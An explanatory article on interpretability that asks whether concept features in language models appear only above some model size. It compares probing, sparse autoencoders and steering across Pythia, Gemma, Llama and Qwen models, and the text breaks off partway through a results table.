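# Does a concept feature need a minimum model size? Comparing what small and mid-sized language models represent

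## What does it mean for a language model to have a feature for a concept?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In language models, they often look for features. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as a place, a sentiment or a language. Open models usually come in several sizes, and a feature found in one size is not always found in another.

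Suppose a researcher finds a direction in an 8-billion-parameter model that separates texts about coffee from texts about other things, but repeats the search in a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family and finds nothing. The coffee feature may have a size threshold, meaning a parameter count below which it is absent and above which it is present. Or the smaller model may represent coffee in a different layer, or in a form that the search method cannot detect. To choose between these explanations, researchers first have to settle what "having a feature" means, and they use the phrase in several ways.

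### Layers, width and directions

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. By current standards neither of the two models above is large: a small model has up to about 4 billion parameters and a mid-sized one about 7 to 14 billion. Nearly all such models are transformers, which process text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass each token through a stack of layers. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads and adds to. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

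$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

The number of entries in this vector is the width of the residual stream. Width tends to grow with the parameter count, but not in step with it, because a larger model can be wider, deeper or both. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of research models of the same name from the non-profit group EleutherAI. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models both have a width of 2,048, but the smaller has 16 layers and the larger has 24. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096.

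A direction is a vector φ in the same space as the residual stream. If φ stands for coffee, the product φᵀh measures how strongly coffee is present in the activations h for a given token. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions, and it holds for some concepts but not others. Barez and colleagues count any geometric structure as a feature, including a curved one, if it both predicts the concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists linear directions, entries in a learned dictionary and components of circuits among the things that researchers call features.

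### Four instruments

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a concept from a model's activations. To find coffee, for example, the researcher collects texts that mention coffee and texts that don't, and records the residual stream h at one layer. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that wᵀh + b is high for the coffee texts and low for the rest, without changing the language model. Testing the probe on texts not used for fitting shows whether it generalizes. A probe needs labeled texts, so it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for.

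To find a **difference-of-means direction**, the researcher averages the activations over the coffee texts and subtracts the average over the other texts. The result points from "no coffee" towards "coffee", and the method needs no classifier. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for honesty, which subtracts activations on prompts that tell the model to lie from activations on prompts that tell it to be honest. The choice of texts matters a good deal. If all the coffee texts come from restaurant reviews, the subtraction may well produce a direction for restaurant reviews.

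**Sparse autoencoder.** A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. It requires no labels. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, give its encoder, its decoder and its loss as

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \quad \hat{x} = W_{dec}f(x) + b_{dec}, \quad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f(x)\|_0.$$

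The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, f(x), most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each non-zero number by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to rebuild x. The loss increases with the reconstruction error and with the number of non-zero values, which is weighted by λ. Raising λ leaves fewer non-zero values but makes the reconstruction worse. The function σ here sets any value below a learned cut-off to zero. Earlier SAEs penalised the size of the values instead of how many were non-zero. Barez and colleagues note that this can make a latent's value too low even when its feature is clearly present.

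Lieberum and colleagues call the entries of the dictionary latents, to distinguish them from the features that the language model is supposed to contain. Researchers label the latents afterwards. For example, in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) collected the 16 passages that most strongly activated each latent and had another language model write a short description. A "coffee latent" is therefore a latent whose top passages seemed to a person or a model to be about coffee.

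**Steering** means changing a model's output by adding a direction to its activations as it runs. The researcher replaces the activation h at a chosen layer with h + αφ, where φ is the direction and α sets the strength, and reads what the model writes. The direction can come from any of the other three instruments. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic researchers increased the activation of a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers shifted towards the bridge. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes probing as measurement and steering as intervention.

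Probes and difference-of-means directions both give each text a score. Researchers often report how good these scores are as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. If three coffee texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two non-coffee texts score 0.6 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a coffee text with a non-coffee text. The coffee text scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "coffee" and "not coffee", which helps when two models produce scores on different scales.

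### Three senses of "present"

A claim that a language model has a feature for a concept can mean that a probe can read the concept from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses that information. It can also mean that some sparse autoencoder has a latent that matches the concept. Or it can mean that the model uses the concept, meaning that changing the concept's representation changes the model's output in the corresponding way.

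A concept can pass any one of these tests and fail another. For example, given the input "She finished her espresso and asked what the capital of France was. The answer is", a probe may well detect the concept of coffee at the last token, because attention can carry information forward from "espresso". But coffee is irrelevant to the next word, so erasing the concept should not change the model's prediction of "Paris".

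A concept can also be decodable without having its own latent. An SAE might spread coffee over latents for hot drinks, breakfast and cafés, with none for coffee itself, while a probe on the same activations detects coffee well. Dictionaries miss features in several other ways too. A latent can also have the right label but the wrong behaviour. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes one such case in its title, a coffee latent that activates on coffins. That latent doesn't track only the drink, so counting it as proof of a coffee feature would be a mistake.

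Steering a model to write about coffee by adding a direction shows that the later layers respond to that direction, but not that ordinary text about coffee ever produces it. For a fuller test, the researcher also removes the direction while the model processes a passage about coffee and checks whether words like "beans" and "roast" become less likely.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the literature conflates whether a concept can be decoded from a model's activations with whether the model uses it. They call these the formation and the use of a representation, and propose a definition that separates them. On their account, a claim about a linear representation is testable only if it names the model, the location inside the model, the exact concept and the data. The concept is linearly represented if some linear map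 predicts it from the activations with an average error of at most ε. Showing that the model uses the representation requires a further experiment, in which a specified change to the representation produces the matching change in output.

Each item on the list can create or remove a size threshold. The researcher chooses the tolerance ε. If accuracy on coffee is 92% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 88% with the 3-billion-parameter model, a 90% requirement means that only the larger model counts as having the feature, even though the difference is modest. Location matters too, since the studies that Lee and colleagues review mostly find that probing and steering work best in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, the best layer was the 15th. Layer 15 of a deeper model is at a different relative depth, so searching the same layer number in both models does not compare equivalent stages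 of the computation.

The exact definition of the concept can matter even more. In a transformer trained on records of Othello games, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues instead trained probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. The activations already contained the information about the board. If the poor result had come from the smaller of two models, it would have looked like a missing feature.

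Some concepts also need more than one direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one direction cannot express a position on a circle. Similarly, Lee and colleagues report that in GPT-J and OLMo 7B, a linear formula maps the activations for a country to those for its capital, but the same approach fails for companies and their chief executives. Earlier work had found that models could learn both kinds of fact well, so a model can apparently give the right answer without storing the relation in the linear form that this method detects.

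### Model size and dictionary width

In this literature, "size" can refer to two different numbers. Model size is the number of parameters in the language model. Dictionary width is the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which is chosen by whoever trains the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, using widths from about 16,000 to about 1 million latents for both. A very small model can also have a fairly wide dictionary. Marcílio-Jr and Eler explored a dictionary of 36,864 latents for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. That dictionary is more than twice as wide as the narrowest one for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

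A careless comparison can easily confuse the effect of model size with the effect of dictionary size. For the residual stream, the Gemma Scope release covers every layer of the 2-billion model at about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and every layer of the 9-billion model at about 16,000 and 131,000. Comparing the wider set for each model therefore doubles the dictionary size as well as changing the model. If a coffee latent then appears only in the larger model, the extra latents could explain it. Even at equal widths, the larger model has fewer latents relative to the size of its residual stream. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 entries, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), so 16,384 latents come to about seven per entry. The 9-billion model has a wider stream, so it gets fewer per entry.

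### The model families

Comparisons across sizes need models that differ in little else, and four open families do most of the work.

| Family | Developer | Main sizes (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B |
| Gemma 2 | Google | 2B, 9B, 27B |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B |
| Llama 2 | Meta | 7B, 13B, 70B |
| Llama 3 series | Meta | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B, 405B |
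| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B |

Pythia is the best-controlled model suite. Biderman and colleagues trained all eight sizes on the same English text in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each, and saved 154 checkpoints per model. They built it because no existing suite combined public data, a known training order and consistent design across sizes. The checkpoints matter because a difference between sizes may appear only late in training. Once training was 45% complete, Pythia models with 2.8 billion parameters or more began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the training text, a pattern largely absent from the smaller models. This finding describes the models' behaviour and doesn't show what changed inside them.

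The sizes in model names are only approximate. Gemma 2 2B has about 2.6 billion parameters. The 70-million Pythia has fewer than 19 million parameters outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Biderman and colleagues recommend excluding those tables when measuring a model's size.

Gemma's advantage is its ready-made SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) released them for all layers of Gemma 3 at all five sizes. Two of those sizes, 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, fall on either side of the line between small and mid-sized. Llama and Qwen also have models on both sides. In all three families, though, differences in training as well as parameter count may contribute to a gap between two sizes.

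Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) observed in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that most research on scale measured performance on benchmarks, with "far less work" on how learned representations change with scale. One question they left open was whether larger models are more or less likely to represent concepts linearly. If they are more likely to, a linear probe could find the concept of coffee in the 8-billion-parameter model and miss it in the 3-billion-parameter one, even though both represent it.

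## Why might a feature need a model of a certain size?

The simplest reason to expect a size threshold is that a small model might not have room for every concept. The residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions, so at most 2,304 directions in it can be perpendicular to one another. People write about far more than 2,304 things. If every concept needed its own perpendicular direction, Gemma 2 2B would have to leave out most concepts, and a wider model could keep some of them.

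### How many directions fit

Models can represent more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√d, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. With 2,304 dimensions, that is 1/48, or about 0.02, so the directions are roughly a degree from a right angle. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, reports that the number of directions that fit at a given small overlap grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

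The price of overlap is interference. Suppose a model writes concept j along a direction a_j with strength z_j, and a probe looks for coffee along a direction b. The probe's reading is then

$$b^\top h = z_{\text{coffee}}\,(b^\top a_{\text{coffee}}) + \sum_{j \neq \text{coffee}} z_j\,(b^\top a_j).$$

The sum on the right is interference. In a passage about a rainy breakfast in Paris, the concepts of rain, breakfast and Paris each shift the coffee reading slightly up or down. One such shift is harmless, but many together can outweigh the signal. Interference therefore depends mostly on how many concepts are active at once, and much less on how many the model represents in total.

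*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that if at most k out of m concepts are active at once, a width on the order of k² log m is enough for linear probes to read all of them to a fixed accuracy, whichever k are active. It also proves that no arrangement of directions works with a much smaller width. Because the required width grows only logarithmically with m, a modest increase in width makes room for many more concepts. Doubling k, however, roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need.

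Those results cover the worst possible combination of concepts. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, studied a milder case, with random directions and one given set of active concepts. The width then only has to grow in proportion to k. Leaving noise aside, a sufficient width is

$$d \geq \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta},$$

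where ε is the largest acceptable error in any reading and δ is the probability of exceeding it. The last row of the table below works this out for two Gemma 2 models, assuming a million concepts, an error of at most 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure. The widths, layer counts and training tokens come from *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
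| Width of the residual stream | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Training tokens | 2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Typical overlap of two random directions | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Concepts active at once, out of a million, that the formula covers | 15 | 23 |

If the number of concepts active at once stays at 15, the extra width raises the total from about 1 million concepts to more than 40 billion. Width alone therefore doesn't limit a model to a small number of concepts, and it is unlikely to be the reason a smaller model would lack one for coffee. However, the formula assumes random directions, which trained models don't have. Vompa notes that "Christmas" and "December" can point in similar directions, and coffee and tea may well do the same.

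### Blurred or missing?

A narrower model can limit interference by representing only the most common features, or it can represent all of them and accept more interference. Only the first option would produce size thresholds. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained a small artificial network to compress up to 10,240 features of varying frequency into a much narrower vector and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing weight decay, a training setting. With little overlap, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the others. With a lot of overlap, it represented all of them, and in most of their tests the error shrank in proportion to 1/width.

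Liu and colleagues then studied four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and concluded that the models behave like the network with heavy overlap. The squared overlap between the models' output vectors for different tokens fell roughly as 1/width. The part of the prediction error that depends on size fell as width to the power −0.91, close to the −1 they expected from their artificial network. On this account, going from a width of 2,304 to 3,584 cuts squared overlap by about 36%. A coffee feature would already exist in the smaller model and become clearer in the larger one.

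That test treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the matrix that turns the final activations into predictions. Concepts in the middle layers could behave differently, especially rare ones, so the result is only indirect evidence about a feature such as the one for coffee.

When concepts share dimensions, a linear probe might miss one that a smaller model does represent. In an extreme case from Shi and colleagues, two rare concepts share a single dimension, and the model represents coffee as +1 and volcanoes as −1. Reading positive values as coffee and negative ones as volcanoes works unless a text mentions both, in which case the two cancel. This nonlinear rule approaches perfect recovery as the concepts get rarer, but a linear readout never accounts for more than half of the variation in either concept.

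### Common skills first

A model needs room for a feature, but it also has to learn the feature in training. The best-known theory that predicts size thresholds concerns what models learn first. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. In this theory, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns quanta in order of usefulness, starting with those that help most often.

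The theory also assumes that usefulness falls off as a power law. The skill of rank k helps to predict a random token with probability

$$p_k \propto k^{-(1+\alpha)}.$$

If every skill takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters learns roughly the first N/C skills. The total error from the skills it lacks shrinks as N to the power −α. The theory was attractive because it could explain why prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, even though some abilities seem to appear suddenly. The smooth curve could be the average of many small jumps. The theory also implies that each skill has its own size threshold, with the skill of rank k needing a model of about C × k parameters.

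Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 on the six smallest of the seven Pythia models they tested. That is enough for a rough calculation of what separates a 3-billion-parameter model from an 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has 8/3, or about 2.7, times as many parameters, so it gets about 2.7 times as far down the list. Skills at the end of its list come up less often than those at the end of the smaller model's list, by a factor of

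$$\left(\tfrac{8}{3}\right)^{1.08} \approx 2.9.$$

Suppose the smaller model has all the skills that help with at least one token in a million, and no rarer ones. The larger model then has those skills too, and adds only the ones that help with between one token in 1 million and one in 2.9 million.

This is an illustration and not a measurement. It depends on several assumptions:

- Every skill takes the same number of parameters.
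- The parameter count, and not the amount of training text, limits what each model learns.
- Training picks up skills strictly in order of how often they help.
- No skill depends on another, and a model never has half a skill.
- The concept feature in question corresponds to one such skill.

Even so, the calculation shows how two apparently conflicting impressions could both be right. Five eighths of the larger model's skills are missing from the smaller one, but all of them are rare, and together they reduce the avoidable part of the prediction error by only about 8%. Researchers should therefore expect to find a familiar concept like coffee in both models, even though most skills picked at random from the larger model would be missing from the smaller one.

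### How well the theory holds up

The quantization model works well on data that fits its assumptions. Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 separate puzzles, some of which came up much more often than others. Each puzzle had a rough minimum network size needed to solve it, but the average error still fell smoothly as the networks grew.

The evidence from language models is more mixed. When Michaud and colleagues compared the error on individual tokens across Pythia sizes, they found that it fell abruptly at one size for some tokens, but at several sizes for most. The theory can explain this if most predictions draw on many skills at once, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They call the assumption that everything models learn is discrete "probably our riskiest".

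They also tried to find the skills directly by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouping those whose predictions seemed to rely on the same parameters. Many groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. Group size fell with rank to the power −1.24, while the theory predicted −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but isn't a strict test of it.

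Later work has kept the general picture and changed the details. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly error falls with more training steps, and it offers alternative models in which skills are still discrete. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends the theory to scarce text. Repeating text does not supply new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much unique text is available. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) applies the same frequency ordering to the latents of sparse autoencoders, which is a separate matter from what the language model has learned.

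The strongest challenge comes from Liu and colleagues, who argue that theories of this kind describe networks with little superposition (overlap between features), where rare features drop out, whereas real language models have a lot of it. Under both accounts, average error can fall smoothly as models grow, so a smooth curve doesn't show which is right. The accounts differ on rare concepts, which a small model should lack under the first and represent faintly under the second.

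### Concepts that take several steps

Some concepts may need a larger model because they take several steps to recognise, even if they are common. To represent "this character is wrong about what is in the cup", a model has to keep track of what is in the cup, work out what the character believes, and then compare the two. The comparison depends on the first two results, and each layer builds on the output of earlier layers. A model with too few layers might therefore be unable to make the comparison, however many examples it is trained on.

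A network can also need more width to compute an answer than to store it. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on fixed-depth networks that compute yes-or-no functions. For the families of functions Adler and Shavit studied, a layer can store exponentially many answers relative to its width, but the number of functions the network can compute grows no faster than about the square of its width. No similar limit is known to hold for the concepts in a trained language model, but the result suggests that a model may have room to store a concept without being able to compute it.

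There is little direct evidence that depth creates thresholds for concepts. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, which seems plenty for a three-step inference, though some of those steps may take several layers each. A model that writes out its reasoning can also get around the limit, because it runs all its layers again for each new token. Liu and colleagues suggest splitting the size-dependent error into a part due to width and a part due to depth. They couldn't estimate the two separately, because developers usually increase both together.

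The Pythia models can partly separate the effects of depth and width. The 1-billion and 1.4-billion-parameter models have the same width but different depths, so if a concept appeared only in the larger one, depth would be the more likely cause. The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models have the same depth but different widths, so depth could not explain a concept that appeared only in the larger one.

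### How a cut-off creates a jump

A sudden change can come from how researchers score the models, as well as from the models themselves. In this invented example, a probe for some concept reaches the following accuracies on five models from one family.

| Parameters | 1B | 2B | 4B | 8B | 16B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

Accuracy rises by 0.06 with each doubling in model size, without a jump at any point. If the researcher counts a feature as present once accuracy reaches 0.80, it "appears" at 8 billion parameters. With a cut-off of 0.70 it appears at 4 billion, and with 0.85 at 16 billion. The apparent minimum size therefore depends on the cut-off. It may also vary between test sets. If the test set has only 200 texts, the standard error on an accuracy of 0.80 is nearly 0.03, so a fresh set of texts could easily put the 8-billion-parameter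 model below the cut-off.

Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) made this kind of argument about emergent abilities, which large models have and smaller ones seemingly lack. They suggested that the choice of metric produced the apparent jumps. Some metrics make gradual progress look like a jump even without an explicit cut-off. For example, if a task gives credit only when all ten tokens of an answer are right, and each token is right independently of the others, raising the accuracy per token from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the score from under 1% to about 35%.

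The reply to Schaeffer's argument is that some changes stay sharp on continuous measures. Michaud and colleagues tracked the error of Pythia models on each token, which is a continuous measure, and on some tokens it still dropped abruptly at a particular model size. They also cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that induction heads, the attention components that let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text, form suddenly during training. But a jump during training is not a jump between model sizes, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their abrupt drops could be noise. Training each size several times from different random starting points would show whether the average also jumps. Schaeffer's argument therefore doesn't rule out real thresholds, but it does mean that a yes-or-no result at each size can't establish one.

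### What else changes with size

Even a real jump between two models in a family may have little to do with their parameter counts, because developers rarely train a small model and a large one in the same way. Google trained Gemma 2 2B on 2 trillion tokens and Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. In the quantization model, a skill also needs a minimum number of examples in the training text, so four times the text brings in skills that are four times rarer. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters brings in skills that are only 2.9 times rarer. A concept found only in Gemma 2 9B could therefore be one that appeared too few times in the smaller model's training text.

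The larger model also trained on more text in the next generation, Gemma 3. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives 4 trillion tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model and 12 trillion for the 12-billion-parameter model. As with Gemma 2, the models learned by distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to possible next tokens, instead of learning only from the token that actually came next. For Gemma 3, Google sampled 256 of the teacher's values for each token. Distillation gives the student more information per token, so it could pick up a feature that a model of the same size would miss if trained only on plain text. It may therefore narrow the difference between sizes, while the larger model's extra training text tends to widen it.

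Pythia avoids both problems because every model size was trained on the same 300 billion tokens without a teacher model. But the 12-billion-parameter model had only about 25 training tokens per parameter, compared with about 300 for the 1-billion-parameter model, so a feature missing from the largest Pythia models might still have appeared with longer training.

Llama 3.2 complicates the comparison further. Meta says it made the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models by pruning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, which means removing parts of the network and training what remained. Distillation from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter models then helped restore performance. If both the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models have a coffee feature, the smaller one may have kept it from the larger one. If only the larger model has the feature, pruning may have removed it, and a 3-billion-parameter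 model trained from scratch might still have learned it.

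## Which features grow clearer with size, and which stay the same?

Much of the evidence on how features change with model size comes from three 2023 studies, which used the Pythia and Llama 2 models. They found that many features get clearer in larger models. Later studies of other concepts, some of them in much smaller models, had more mixed results.

### Neurons that appear, split or stay the same

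The earliest of the three studies looked for features in single neurons, the units inside a model's MLPs. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features. These ranged from parts of speech and capital letters to programming languages and people's occupations. Each of their linear probes could use at most k neurons, and they lowered k from 256 to 1 to see how few would do. They scored each probe by its F1,

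$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

where precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct and recall is the share of real cases that it finds.

On average, larger models concentrated a feature in fewer neurons, but individual features varied. Facts about people, and some contexts such as a programming language, had their own neuron only in the larger models. Other features split, so where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals, a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Many features either stayed the same, including parts of speech and compound words such as "social security", or came and went between sizes in no clear order.

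Gurnee and colleagues used the quantization model, in which larger models learn rarer things, to explain why new features appear as models grow. Splitting can make a larger model seem to have lost a feature that it still has. For example, a one-neuron probe for capitals may score worse on the larger model.

A feature that "appears" in this sense may not need a minimum model size either, because the smaller model may represent it with several neurons. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. A probe would then do well if it used all three neurons but badly if it used only one.

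Two models can also have the same kind of neuron but depend on it to very different degrees. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a single neuron that responds to French text in the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, the model's prediction error on French rose by 8%. Doing the same in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, raised the error by 0.2%.

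### Places and dates

Researchers soon moved from studying neurons to studying directions. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) called individual neurons "the wrong level of analysis" for most features and probed the whole residual stream instead. They collected between 20,000 and 40,000 names for each of six datasets. Three datasets covered places, with one each for the world, the United States and New York City. The other three covered historical figures with their year of death; songs, films and books with their release date; and newspaper headlines with their publication date.

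They ran each name through the model, recorded the residual stream at its last token, and fitted a linear map W from the activations A to the true coordinates or dates Y by minimising

$$\|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2.$$

The second term discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. The table gives the R² on names the probe had not seen, at 60% of each model's depth. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

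| Dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| US places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Scores in every row rise with model size, but by very different amounts. World places were already easy to read at 7 billion parameters, while headlines and New York City places had much more room to improve. A nonlinear probe scored about 0.015 higher than a linear one on world places in both the smallest and the largest model, so the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't seem to hold much information about places that linear probes miss.

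The trend also depends on the measure. Gurnee and Tegmark calculated a "proximity error", the share of other places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than the probe's prediction for that place. For world places, this was 0.071 at 7 billion parameters, 0.068 at 13 billion and 0.071 at 70 billion, so it does not show the slight improvement with size found on the other measure.

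Larger models may differ from smaller ones more in how many places they have learned than in the quality of their directions for latitude and longitude. If a model has never learned where a small school in Queens is, the probe will misplace it even if those directions are good. A higher R² would then be evidence of more knowledge, not of a new feature. Llama 2 7B also makes some use of its date information. When Gurnee and Tegmark fixed the activation of one date-sensitive neuron at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

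Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and again larger models did better. But the Pythia models did much worse than the Llama models, even though the largest Pythia is almost the same size as the smallest Llama 2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspected this was because Pythia was trained on less text, about 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama 2. They didn't test this, but size can't explain a gap between two models of nearly equal size.

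A later paper, *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026), studies the shape of the representation by fitting curved surfaces to Llama 2 7B's activations on the same US places, songs, films and books.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, asked whether Llama 2 models have one direction that separates true statements from false ones regardless of topic. They used templates to write simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" or "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", along with negated versions. They then used principal component analysis to plot the models' activations along the directions in which the activations varied most.

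The plots for number comparisons changed a good deal with size:

- At 7 billion parameters, statements clustered by surface wording, for instance by whether they contained "eighty".
- At 13 billion, true and false statements separated, but "larger than" and "smaller than" statements did so in opposite directions.
- At 70 billion, both kinds separated along the same direction.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent the surface of a text and larger ones add more abstract concepts such as truth. However, their plots show only the directions with the most variation, so they could miss a truth direction in the 7-billion-parameter model if it varies less than the directions for number words. The choice of probe also mattered more for this model, where the difference-of-means probe did worse than the others. On the two larger models, it did about as well.

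Their steering experiments covered the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter models. They added a truth direction while the model processed a false statement and measured how far its answer moved from "FALSE" to "TRUE". If D is the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, steered}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model treats false statements as confidently true. A difference-of-means direction computed from both kinds of number comparison had an effect of 0.26 at 13 billion parameters and 0.66 at 70 billion. A direction computed the same way from statements about cities and their negations had effects of 0.85 and 0.81. The smaller model therefore had a direction that worked just as well as the larger model's, but the number comparisons were a poor way to find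 it.

### The same concept at 1 and 2 billion parameters

The smallest model in that study had 7 billion parameters. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) used three of that study's collections of true and false statements to probe two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They also probed for toxicity, sentiment in film reviews, and "reasoning", meaning questions that require linking several facts rather than recalling one. Each probe used a difference-of-means direction, and they corrected for overlapping features when measuring accuracy. Each concept had 10,000 examples, a fifth of them for testing, and guessing would score 50%.

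| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 90.0% | 90.9% |
| Reasoning | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 80.1% | 63.0% |
| Truthfulness | 88.2% | 55.2% |

Probes can therefore easily tell true statements from false ones in the larger of these two models, at least when the training and test statements come from the same collections. Marks and Tegmark ran a harder test, in which they trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish vocabulary. These probes reached more than 95% accuracy in models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Palit and colleagues did not repeat this test, so a general truth direction could still be weaker in Gemma 2 2B.

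Palit and colleagues interpret Llama's low scores as a sign of weaker representations at 1 billion parameters. But the two models also differ in developer, training, and the layer probed. Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the probe's score rose most steeply, which was layer 1 for truthfulness in Llama. A better layer would probably not close the gap, because they required the chosen layer to score within a few points of the best one, and accuracy hardly changed across Llama's layers.

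### Facts a model can and cannot recall

Whether a model can supply a missing fact is a separate question from whether a statement is true. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether a model's activations indicate, before it answers, that it will recall a fact correctly. They gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is", and probed the residual stream at the last token.

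A test fact counted as "known" if more of the correct answer's tokens were among the model's 500 most likely predictions than among the least likely 30% of its vocabulary. It counted as "forgotten" if the reverse was true.

| Model | Accuracy | Baseline | Gain | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0.000 | 0.551 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.028 | 0.842 |
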